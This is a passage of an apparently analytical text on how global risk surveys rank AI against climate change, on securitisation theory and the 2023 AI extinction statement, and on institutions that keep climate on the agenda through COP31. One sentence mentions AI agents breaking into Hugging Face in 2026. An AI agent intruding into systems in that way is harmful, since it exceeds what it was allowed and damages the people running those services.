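| AXA, experts | 1st, up from 4th | 2nd, down from 1st |
| AXA, public | 2nd, up from 7th | 1st, unchanged |

In the ranking that attracted the most attention, Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts put AI and big data first for the first time since the survey began. Climate change had led the experts' list every year since 2018 except 2020, when the pandemic displaced it. Of the experts who put AI among their top risks, 54% thought it was emerging rapidly and only 9% (3% in Europe) thought public authorities were well prepared.

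Headlines such as Intelligent Insurer's *AI overtakes climate change as top global threat* left out the public's ranking, which still put climate change first, both overall and in every age group. But AI had risen from seventh to second in that ranking in a single year.

In the Forum's survey, AI rose further between the two-year and ten-year rankings than any other risk. Environmental risks also rose, but by less. In the two-year ranking, extreme weather fell from second to fourth and pollution from sixth to ninth. Critical change to Earth systems, which includes collapsing ice sheets and thawing permafrost, fell seven places to 24th, and biodiversity loss fell five to 26th. In the ten-year ranking, however, extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems took the first three places.

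AI probably did not cause the short-term fall in the Forum's environmental rankings, because AI ranked only 30th over the same two years. The risks that climbed were mostly economic. Geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures) rose eight places to first. Recession and inflation also rose eight places each, from lower starting positions.

### Importance and imminence in the UN survey

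When the UN published its second survey in September 2026, its own news service put war in the headline. The story, which allAfrica republished, opened with the news that large-scale war now "tops their list of fears", although the UN still listed inaction on climate change as the most important risk.

The two statements concern different measures. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) specifies that war climbed 16 places in imminence. The climb could not have been in importance, because war already ranked tenth on that measure in 2024 and could rise only nine more places. In 2026, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war to harm a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% expected it within seven years.

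War became more important as well as more imminent. It was the only risk in the top six on all four of the survey's measures: importance, imminence, lack of preparedness and number of links to other dangers. Climate inaction held first place for importance, so war must have risen from tenth to between second and sixth.

The other large moves that Xinhua lists also appear to be changes in imminence. Financial crisis and supply chain collapse each rose 12 places, while biodiversity decline fell 17 and large-scale pollution fell 10. A risk can fall in imminence just because respondents now expect other dangers to arrive sooner. The UN reports only a slight decline in the importance of environmental risks as a category.

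A risk's place also depends on whether the UN takes preparedness into account. In 2024 it called 11 risks "global vulnerabilities" because respondents considered them both important and poorly prepared for. These included AI, although it ranked only 17th for importance. Inaction on climate change ranked first but was left out because respondents thought multilateral institutions were better prepared for it than for any other risk in the survey. They scored those institutions' preparedness at 4.8 for climate inaction and 4.1 for AI, compared with an average of 4.3.

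Anyone asking where the UN system most needed new institutions could therefore have put AI ahead of climate change two years before AXA's experts did. The case was stronger by 2026, when AI and frontier technologies ranked 24th out of 28 for preparedness. However, institutions can be well prepared for a risk without having solved it. Respondents rated institutions highest on identifying the climate risk (5.5), and lower on reducing it (4.6) and limiting the damage (4.4).

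### Why the rankings disagree

The choice of respondents is the most obvious possible explanation, particularly AXA's choice of "experts". In 2025, 82% of them, nearly 3,000 people, worked at AXA, mainly in risk management, and most of the others were its professional contacts in financial services. The AXA employees may read the same internal briefings and think about the same kinds of insurance claim. They are experts in risk, but few are likely to be experts in AI or the climate.

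An insurer's staff may also see insurance differently from the public. AXA (2025) reported that 89% of the experts and 72% of the public thought insurers had an important role in protecting people from future risks. But the panel's composition cannot explain all of the 2026 results, because AI also rose five places among the public, most of whom have no connection with AXA.

The Forum's panel is also skewed towards business, which supplied 38% of respondents, while government supplied only 10%. More than half of respondents lived in Europe or North America, while 12.5% lived in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia, which are home to about two-fifths of the world's people. The UN's results suggest that where respondents live affects how they rank AI. In 2024 AI was among the ten most important risks in eastern and south-eastern Asia and in north Africa and western Asia, but it did not enter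 the top ten in Europe and North America until 2026.

The wording of the lists matters at least as much. The Forum splits AI, like climate change, across several risks. A respondent worried about AI-generated propaganda might choose "misinformation and disinformation", which ranked second over two years. Someone worried about AI-assisted hacking might choose "cyber insecurity", which ranked sixth. The Forum also includes losing work to automation in its definition of poor job prospects, which ranked 13th.

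The World Economic Forum gives two possible reasons for AI's 30th place. Respondents may have treated AI as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict or misinformation, or they may have considered its dangers relatively distant.

The longer time horizon explains why AI rose from 30th over two years to fifth over ten, but not why it ranked eighth for 2026 alone. A danger expected in the 2030s should rank lowest for the shortest period. The change of method is a better explanation. For 2026 each respondent had one vote, so a small group of very worried people was enough to rank AI highly. It received 4% of the votes, from roughly 50 people. For the two-year ranking the Forum averaged everyone's ratings, including those of the unconcerned majority.

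For example, in a hypothetical panel of ten people, nine rate the severity of AI at 3 and one rates it at 7, for an average of 3.4. All ten rate pollution at 4, so it ranks above AI on average severity. But if each member has to name the single most likely crisis, the member who rated AI at 7 votes for AI, and pollution may get no votes because everyone worries more about something else.

The Forum's figures for pollution fit this explanation. Pollution ranked ninth for severity over two years but 24th in the vote for 2026, almost the reverse of AI's result. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the Forum publishes average answers but not their spread.

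In AXA's survey, a respondent who moves AI into a full top ten has to remove another risk, and only one risk can come first. Climate change could have lost first place between 2025 and 2026 even if all the experts had become more worried about it, as long as their worry about AI had grown more. The Forum's severity scale and the UN's ratings do not force this choice, since a respondent can give every risk the highest mark. Although AXA's ranking produced the headlines, it is therefore the least suitable of the three for showing that concern about climate has fallen.

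The rankings also date from different times. The Forum published its report in January 2026, but its respondents had answered by September 2025, ten months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and a year before AXA and the UN published their results. AI changed quickly during that year, so some of the gap between 30th and 1st may reflect a change of opinion. The Forum's next report, due in January 2027, should help show how much, because its method will probably stay much the same.

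Comparing results within each survey helps to separate these causes. The Forum asked the same people about the same list of risks, and AI ranked 8th, 30th or 5th depending on the question and time horizon, a range of 25 places. When AXA asked experts and the public the same question in 2026, their rankings of AI differed by one place, down from three in 2025. This suggests that the question and time horizon affect AI's rank more than the choice of respondents does, though AXA's experts and public may have more similar views than other groups would.

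### How a risk loses rank without losing concern

A ranking shows only the order of the risks, and their scores may be very close. In the UN's 2024 survey, inaction on climate change scored 37.2 for importance and the lowest-scoring risk, an event in space, scored 23.4. Most of the 28 risks were bunched in the middle. The eight risks ranked 10th to 17th were within 1.6 points of one another, and AI was 17th, at 31.0.

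Suppose that AI's score had risen to 32.7, an increase of about 5%, and that nobody had changed their mind about anything else:

| Risk | Score in 2024 | Rank in 2024 | Score after AI rises | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass movement of people | 33.2 | 9 | 33.2 | 9 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 | 17 | 32.7 | 10 |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 10 | 32.6 | 11 |
| Biological risks | 32.3 | 11 | 32.3 | 12 |
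| New pandemic | 32.1 | 12 | 32.1 | 13 |
| Collapse of the rule of law | 32.0 | 13 | 32.0 | 14 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 31.7 | 14 | 31.7 | 15 |
| Global financial crisis | 31.6 | 15 | 31.6 | 16 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 16 | 31.1 | 17 |

AI rises seven places and enters the top ten. The seven risks it passes each drop one place, which pushes war out of the top ten, although respondents are exactly as worried about all seven as before. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI had overtaken nuclear weapons, pandemics and war, but it would be wrong to add that the world had stopped worrying about them.

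A risk's score can also fall without changing its rank. Climate inaction was 1.2 points ahead of large-scale pollution in 2024, so its score could have fallen by 1.1 points and it would still have ranked first. Something similar may have happened in AXA's 2025 survey. Ipsos argued that talk of climate "fatigue" was overstated because experts and the public both still ranked climate change first. But Risk & Insurance's *The Fragmentation Factor* (2025) reported that the gaps between the top three risks had narrowed dramatically, with geopolitical instability and cyber threats close behind climate change. Climate change's first-place ranking is therefore weak evidence against fatigue.

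Showing that people care less about a danger therefore requires scores as well as ranks. In the Forum's 2026 report, every environmental risk had a lower two-year severity score than in the previous report, so concern fell in absolute terms as well as relative to other risks. This is better evidence of falling concern than AXA's ranking, but it covers only one network of leaders over one year. In the long run, the same respondents were still more pessimistic about the environment than about anything else, and nearly three-quarters expected a "turbulent" or "stormy" decade for it, the two worst of five possible answers.

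### Closer to home

Global rankings can also hide what people fear in their own country. In a separate poll between March and June 2025, the World Economic Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to choose the five biggest threats to their country over the next two years. Most national lists consist largely of economic troubles such as recession, inflation and unemployment.

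AI ranked first in Germany and Kuwait, second in Ghana and third in Indonesia, but it did not make the top five in neighbouring France or Austria. Extreme weather ranked first in Greece and second in Austria, Japan and the Dominican Republic. The poll averaged fewer than 100 respondents per economy, so a handful of people could move a risk several places, and the difference between Germany and these two neighbours may not last. The poll does suggest that an executive can worry about AI or the climate as a global problem while expecting a recession to do more damage at home.

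Allianz, a German insurer, asks risk specialists about an even narrower subject, the dangers facing businesses. AI rose from tenth place in Allianz's 2025 *Risk Barometer* to second in January 2026, behind cyber incidents. Only months earlier, the Forum's respondents had ranked AI 30th. The two results are compatible because AI can harm a company through a faulty product, a lawsuit or a faster competitor without threatening the world.

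Chapman University in California uses another method in its *Survey of American Fears*. It gives a sample of American adults a long list that mixes public dangers with private ones, such as the death of a relative, and asks how afraid they are of each. It ranks the fears by the share who answer "afraid" or "very afraid". Corrupt government officials came first every year from 2015 to 2025. Few lists of global risks have a comparable item, and AXA's survey does not include one.

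People surveyed by Chapman can say they fear everything on the list, so one percentage can rise without another falling. This makes the survey better than AXA's for finding out whether fear of one danger has fallen. However, it covers only one country, and fearing something is different from thinking that governments should deal with it first.

### What the rankings are worth

These rankings were poor forecasts on at least one important occasion. In January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in China, the Forum published a report that ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. AXA's experts ranked pandemics first later that year, after the pandemic had arrived. Respondents seem better at noticing a crisis than at anticipating one. If so, AI's rise in 2026 may partly reflect the news of that summer.

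The surveys can still be useful despite one bad miss, and a good forecaster could also have given a pandemic a low probability for any particular year. The World Economic Forum does not present its report as predictions, and the UN calls its own a snapshot of perceptions. Newspapers rarely repeat these caveats when they report which risk ranked first.

The scoring is also badly suited to existential risk. A respondent who believes AI could kill everyone can give it at most 7 out of 7 for severity on the Forum's scale, the same score that someone who expects a very bad drought can give food and water shortages. The scale does not distinguish a disaster that humanity would survive from one that it would not. For people who share Ord's estimates, that distinction is the main reason to worry more about AI than climate change.

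The respondents' knowledge is uneven too. The Forum weights everyone equally, so an economist's opinion of ice sheets counts for as much as a glaciologist's. Specialists may exaggerate the danger they study, so there is reason to ask others as well, but an average of mostly non-specialist opinions tends to follow whatever those people have been reading, which may well include earlier risk reports. The UN drew on more than 40 such reports to make its list, and a danger that nobody has yet named has little chance of appearing on the next list. The Forum partly guards against this by letting respondents nominate risks they think are missing.

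The United Nations accepts that technical assessments of risk are important, but defends its method by arguing that perceptions "directly influence what actions can be taken" at local, national and international level. They reflect what people value, help institutions set priorities and affect support for policies. A technically excellent plan will probably fail if ministers do not believe in the danger it addresses, so it is useful to know what they and the people around them believe, even if they are wrong.

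This is a good reason to conduct the survey but a weak reason to allocate money by its results. If perceptions determine which problems get help, mistaken perceptions do more harm, and publishing them under the UN's name may reinforce them. The UN's analysts recognize part of this problem. According to allAfrica, they caution that the environmental risks that fell in the 2026 ranking have become less visible but not less dangerous, and that issues often lose funding when they get less attention. In the same survey, 86% of respondents said there was already too little money for reducing risks.

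## How a risk is framed as a threat to all humanity

Two governments can agree that AI is extremely dangerous, yet one may want a treaty to slow it down while the other wants to build it before an enemy does. They differ in their *framing*, which means presenting an issue as one kind of problem rather than another. Framing affects who is expected to act and how, and it matters most when someone claims that survival is at stake.

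### Securitisation

In the 1990s, Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other researchers in Copenhagen argued that an issue becomes a matter of security only when someone describes it as one and convinces others. They called this process *securitisation*.

According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), securitisation begins when a speaker, or "securitising actor", presents something as an immediate threat to the existence of a "referent object", whatever needs protection. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, emergency measures that would normally be out of the question become legitimate. The definition that Stritzel (2007) quotes from Buzan and Wæver covers only claims that are accepted. A claim that nobody accepts is just an attempt, or "securitising move".

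| | Iraq, 2002–03 | Atomic energy, 1946 | AI, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | US and British governments | Scientists and some US officials | AI researchers and company heads |
| Threatened object | The United States and its allies | Humanity | Humanity |
| Threat | Weapons that Iraq turned out not to have | Atomic war | Extinction from AI |
| Audience | Legislators and the public | The great powers | Governments and the public |
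| Exceptional measure | Invasion | International control of atomic materials and plants | None specified |

The Iraq case shows that a securitisation can succeed when the threat does not exist. It can also fail when the threat is real. Britain's House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019, but the government gained no exceptional powers and climate policy continued through ordinary legislation.

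Security language also has a milder form, which presents a danger as a risk rather than a threat. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish a threat, which calls for defence against an enemy or an imminent harm, from a risk, which calls for precautions and continuous management. They coded 25 texts on AI from US government bodies, technical organisations and news media. In a national security commission's report, which mentioned China 696 times, 10.7% of coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.3% regulation. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.6% concerned militarisation and 20.3% regulation.

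Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast mainly to the two bodies' different jobs. The commission's report dates from Donald Trump's first term, so a change of president or the passage of four years could also explain some of the contrast.

### Why great powers fail to treat shared threats as shared

Most early research on securitisation was about states and similar groups, which easily come to see one another as threats. It is harder to find an audience for claims made on behalf of humanity. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced the term *macrosecuritisation* for claims on a larger scale than the state. The standard example is the Cold War, which turned many local conflicts into parts of a single struggle. But each side was defending its own way of life. People who warn about climate change and AI are attempting something more ambitious,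 because they ask rivals to protect the same thing.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states so rarely do this. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page that reproduces the abstracts of his work, sets out the argument of the dissertation he completed shortly before his death. Sears argued that because no world government can act for humanity, the great powers decide whether a macrosecuritisation succeeds. Their leaders may believe either of two accounts of the danger. In "humanity securitisation" the danger is the technology itself and the remedy is mutual restraint, while in "national securitisation" the danger is that a rival will get the technology first and the remedy is to stay ahead. Macrosecuritisation fails when leaders fear the rival more than the shared threat.

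According to Sears, three conditions affect which story wins:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is
- how powerful the domestic groups promoting each story are, and what they stand to gain
- what political leaders believe about the threat

He examined attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. The atomic case fits his theory best. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control the dangerous stages of atomic production. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither trusted the other to follow through if it acted first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.

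The ban on biological weapons is harder to interpret as a success for humanity securitisation. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States acted largely for national reasons, because its research could have helped its adversaries to acquire such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme.

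Sears's theory also leaves cause and effect unclear. Intense rivalry could both lead leaders to adopt the national story and make agreement impossible, in which case the story would not have caused the failure. Three detailed cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Sears died in March 2023, before the extinction statement and the summits, so later events are a fairer test of his theory than the cases he chose. Humanity securitisation had some success at first. In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. But a year later, a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches humans at most mental tasks, and President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

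Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote both as signs of a belief that a race is under way. They doubt that it is. China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and the US government has allowed some advanced chips to be sold there, which would be odd in an all-out race. They worry that talk of a race could persuade China to join one. If it did, the national story would have helped create the rivalry that Sears considered fatal.

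### Rendall on the history of the bomb

Matthew Rendall, the first of those three authors, had already extended Sears's work in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He asked why the world adopted nuclear weapons and why it still has them. His summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons.

In the 1940s leading scientists called for international control of atomic energy, and some people wanted a world government. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armed forces and alliances depended on the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new and its dangers are still in dispute, and becomes harder to control as they become clear.

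The second reason is that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, although they would make one far more destructive. Leaders and citizens benefit now, while much of the potential harm falls on other countries and future generations. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented figure of 1% a year, a president serving four years faces a risk of about 4%, which may seem tolerable, so each president has a reason to leave the problem to the next. Over a century the risk is 63%, and over three centuries 95%.

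Rendall concludes that deterrence will eventually fail, but this assumes the yearly risk stays fairly constant. If that risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the total chance of failure would never exceed about 18%. His argument is therefore strongest against governments that rely on deterrence without making it safer.

He also cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. Research from 1986 attributed this to people's beliefs that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future and that they could do nothing about it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, write that policymakers similarly tend to "eternalize" nuclear weapons and climate change, treating them as permanent conditions.

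*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) puts more weight on identity. It argues that nuclear powers pursue "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are and how the world works, even when nuclear weapons put them in physical danger.

Rendall doubts that the danger from AI would be over once people made superintelligence share their goals. Many researchers regard this as a single hurdle, which is why AI may seem unlike the bomb, but he thinks the work might be long and messy and a solution might not last. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. In it, companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and nobody knows which one it is. Each further step can look worthwhile to someone who cares mostly about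 the near future.

AI could become entrenched faster than nuclear weapons did. Nuclear weapons cost governments money, whereas AI earns revenue for its owners and is useful to ordinary people, so more people would resist giving it up. But warnings about AI began well before anyone had built superintelligence.

### Borrowing, ranking and bundling

People who warn about AI usually compare it with an older danger. They can *borrow* the older danger's standing by mentioning AI alongside it, *rank* the two by claiming that one deserves at least as much concern as the other, or *bundle* several dangers into one appeal for action.

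On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared in a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside two other "societal-scale risks", pandemics and nuclear war. This is the best-known case of linking a new risk to established ones. Most readers already took pandemics and nuclear war seriously, so they could accept AI as a danger of the same kind without first studying the technical arguments.

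The one-sentence statement was also easy to sign. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) notes that it attracted many leading figures who had not signed an open letter two months earlier. That letter called for a six-month halt in the development of more powerful systems, while the new statement contained no specific demand. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as a threat-based macrosecuritisation that goes beyond conventional risk management. This seems too strong, because signing it was consistent with wanting a worldwide ban, a testing agency or simply more research.

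The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* does not mention climate change. Its introduction explains that the statement was kept short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. The introduction does not explain the choice of risks to which AI is compared.

The statement is about extinction, which few researchers expect from climate change, and this may partly explain why it leaves climate change out. It cannot be the whole reason, because the statement includes nuclear war, and Ord's *The Precipice* gives nuclear war and climate change about the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing existential catastrophe. Politics may also have played a part. Climate policy divides American politicians by party, so mentioning climate change could have reduced conservative support for the statement, though people on the left could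 equally have seen the omission as a political choice.

The statement probably did not omit climate change as a slight. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists professors who study climate change among the signatories, and a commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread, was pleased to find the climate campaigner Bill McKibben there. But readers made the comparison themselves. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, one critic objected to putting AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics", although the statement had not mentioned climate change.

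Comparing AI with an earlier threat also shapes expectations about the solution. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, one commenter opposed a comparison with the hole in the ozone layer because governments had dealt with that so successfully that AI would sound easy to fix. The nuclear comparison has the opposite problem of making AI sound hard to fix. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for the conversations that "nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb", but those scientists' warnings of an arms race did not prevent one.

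In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis asked the world to take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". He said that the response to climate change had come too late and that the world must not repeat that delay with AI. His remarks appeared in a *Guardian* report, reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*.

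Hassabis compared AI risk to climate change both to show how serious it was and to warn against delay. He proposed starting with a scientific body like the IPCC, followed by an international laboratory for AI safety modelled on the physics centre CERN, and perhaps eventually an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He cautioned that none of these models was "directly applicable". Less than two years later, the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI, which many others had also proposed.

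Claiming that AI risk ranks equally with climate change is more precise than borrowing its framing, so the claim is easier to attack. Critics can ask whether the evidence is equally strong, since climate scientists have long temperature records while AI researchers have to argue about machines that nobody has built. Ranking also suggests that one cause may gain at the other's expense. One Slashdot reader suspected that AI companies wanted the money meant for the climate. Another joked that treating AI like the climate crisis would mean ignoring it while the people most responsible campaigned against action.

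Guterres has preferred to present climate change and AI together. At Davos in January 2025, he named the climate crisis and the ungoverned expansion of AI as threats that needed a global response. The word "ungoverned" makes the lack of rules part of the problem, so the remedy is international rules, which the UN exists to negotiate. His wording is therefore a better argument for the UN itself than Hassabis's, which would suit a scientific body or a laboratory.

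In February 2024, the Elders, a group of former statesmen and campaigners that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute that grouped together climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and ungoverned AI. They blamed short-sighted leadership for the failure to deal with these risks. They called for money to replace fossil fuels, a pandemic treaty, new nuclear arms talks and international governance of AI.

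Bundling risks avoids a contest between them, and each risk can bring its own supporters. It also describes the dangers well if they really do share a cause, such as leaders who discount the future. But the remedies differ, so oil producers, nuclear powers and AI companies would each resist a different part of the Elders' letter. A government can praise the general appeal and act only on the part it finds easiest. Shiffman's work on health campaigns suggests that an unclear request seriously handicaps a campaign, and it is harder to keep four requests clear than one.

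### Does talk of extinction persuade people?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of three surveys that used the exact wording of the 2023 statement. YouGov polled 1,001 US voters in July 2023, and 70% agreed with the statement. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. In March 2026, 93% of 89 people attending a talk at Harvard agreed before it began.

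These figures show that support varies greatly between groups, but not that the word "extinction" persuaded anyone. To test that, researchers would have to give some respondents a version about a different risk, such as unemployment or fraud, and compare the answers. Agreeing is also easy, because the word "alongside" lets respondents add AI to the list without removing anything.

The Harvard talk provides some evidence of persuasion. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI would threaten extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after, estimating the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded.

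| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges, so a few people crossing a boundary could move the median by 20 points. Agreement with the 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%, or roughly two people, while strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%.

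The newcomers' results are the most interesting because none of the 15 moved downwards. But the study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The fall among experts comes from two people. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so the change may not have lasted. At most, the study suggests that an hour of argument about extinction can persuade interested people who have not heard it before. It is much weaker evidence that a one-sentence warning in the news can do the same.

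### The objection to emergency framing

Many scholars of security would rather keep issues out of emergency politics even when a warning works. According to *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation*, most of the literature stresses the harm that securitisation does to democratic debate and to the people it excludes, though some scholars credit it with putting new issues on the agenda. Governments can also use an emergency to extend their power. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raised this concern about Sears's earlier proposal to centre security policy on humanity's survival, asking whether it would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

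Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list mass surveillance, a military race and attacks on a rival's data centres among the possible results of framing AI as a threat to all humanity. They prefer to treat AI as a risk that governments manage permanently. Many useful rules do not require an emergency. Biden's executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report on training and test results, and drug companies and aircraft makers accept comparable duties as routine.

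Advocates of the extinction framing can reply that routine rules are not enough if the danger is as large as they believe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves think that compulsory government registration and control of all AI above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first. Researchers who expect extinction would also be misleading the public if they described AI as an ordinary product hazard.

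People can take warnings of extinction from AI seriously without supporting a race to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it would be foolish to ignore such warnings, even if they are probably unfounded, and conclude that the United States should work with China on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also considered superintelligence extremely dangerous, but he argued in 2024 that the United States had to stay ahead, partly so that it would have time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the US government would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has pursued "global AI dominance" and shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned with human goals.

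The word "extinction" therefore affects policy less than its critics fear. Naming a foreign rival as the main threat seems more likely to lead to the policies they oppose, but even this can have good effects. For example, when a country makes its AI companies protect their models from foreign spies, the models also become harder for terrorists to steal.

The objection about fatigue is harder to answer. Calling something an emergency implies that it will end soon, but climate change will last for generations, and Rendall expects the danger from AI to be prolonged too. If the predicted disaster does not arrive soon, people may stop listening, or they may still believe in it but put it out of their minds, as the surveys on nuclear war suggest. The best reply is that alarm need not last as long as the danger if governments use it to create lasting laws and institutions.

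## What keeps a risk on the agenda after alarm fades

Downs observed that institutions often outlast the alarm that created them. Climate change, pandemics and AI can help show how, because their institutions are at different stages. Climate diplomacy has had permanent institutions for more than thirty years, while the pandemic treaty is still unfinished. The UN's AI bodies are little more than a year old, and governments can reconsider them in 2027.

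### How attention becomes routine

The simplest way to keep a risk on the agenda is to schedule regular meetings about it. A treaty that requires its members to meet every year gives ministers a deadline for having something to announce, and gives journalists a reason to cover the subject in a year without a disaster. Rules of procedure can strengthen this effect. In the UN climate talks, any item that negotiators fail to finish goes onto the next session's agenda unless they decide otherwise. Opponents therefore need everyone's agreement to remove an unfinished item, whereas a new item in the Security Council needs enough votes to get onto the agenda at all.

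Scientific panels with a reporting cycle similarly bring evidence back to attention at regular intervals. A slow danger produces little news of its own, but a major report draws coverage and gives delegates an agreed text to cite instead of arguing about the science again.

Reporting duties help keep a risk on governments' agendas. If a country has to publish its emissions every two years, a ministry needs people to collect the figures, and campaigners can compare them with what the country promised. Budgets have a similar effect, since an agency with staff and an annual grant usually continues until somebody decides to close it.

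Professions and industries probably do the most to keep a risk on the agenda, because their members keep lobbying after the public loses interest. The International Energy Agency expected the world to invest about $2.2 trillion in clean energy, grids and storage in 2025, roughly twice as much as in fossil fuels. Many of the people who earn a living from that investment would favour climate policy even if they never thought about the climate. They can still lose, as they did in July 2025, when the US Congress cut short tax credits for wind and solar power even though Republican districts had received much of the investment.

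All these devices can also outlast their usefulness. An annual conference guarantees a problem some attention, but it can meet for decades while the problem gets worse.

### The climate calendar

The IPCC's volunteer authors assess published research rather than conducting new studies for it. Their reports have three main volumes, covering the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. The IPCC has completed six rounds of reports since 1988, and some reports were timed to suit negotiations. Its first, in 1990, informed the negotiations for the climate convention, and governments at the 2015 Paris conference requested its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. That routine request led to fresh alarm, because the report helped fuel the wave of climate protests that followed.

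Members of the UN climate convention have held a Conference of the Parties, or COP, every year since 1995 except 2020, when Covid-19 forced a postponement. Under the Paris Agreement, each country also submits a new national plan every five years and reports on its progress every two, and all the parties review their collective progress every five. Countries face no penalty for a weak plan, so the system relies on embarrassment and the example set by other countries. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new plans, but more than 100 had submitted one by the end of that year.

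Since then, US withdrawals have tested how much of this depends on a single country. President Trump began the country's second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month his administration stopped federal scientists from attending an IPCC meeting in China. It also cancelled $4 billion that earlier governments had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the 1992 convention. No country had left the convention before, and departure takes effect a year after formal notice.

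Others partly filled the gap. In June 2025 governments raised the core budget of the convention's secretariat by 10%, to €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027. Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to help cover the missing US dues, and a group of American universities arranged to nominate authors for the IPCC. These measures kept the meetings and reports going but did not replace the $4 billion.

The United States has also put pressure on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank without leaving them. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the IMF of spending disproportionate time on climate change, gender and social issues, and called on the World Bank to return to its core work. His department then pressed the bank to abandon its target of devoting 45% of its lending to projects with climate benefits. The United States holds about 16% of the votes in each institution,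 enough to block changes to their founding rules but not to dictate everyday policy. In June 2025 the bank lifted its ban on financing nuclear power and agreed to consider some gas production. Only the gas decision clearly conflicts with its climate goals, because nuclear power is low-carbon.

The lending target obliged the bank's staff to count climate lending every year, which kept climate change on the bank's agenda, but it also gave opponents a single number to attack.

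### What happened at COP31

The November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, was the hardest test of the calendar so far. It was the longest COP in history, ending two days late on 22 November without the "Antalya pact", a general political statement meant to sum up the conference. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Many developing countries were angry about money, including the lack of a decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to a warmer climate.

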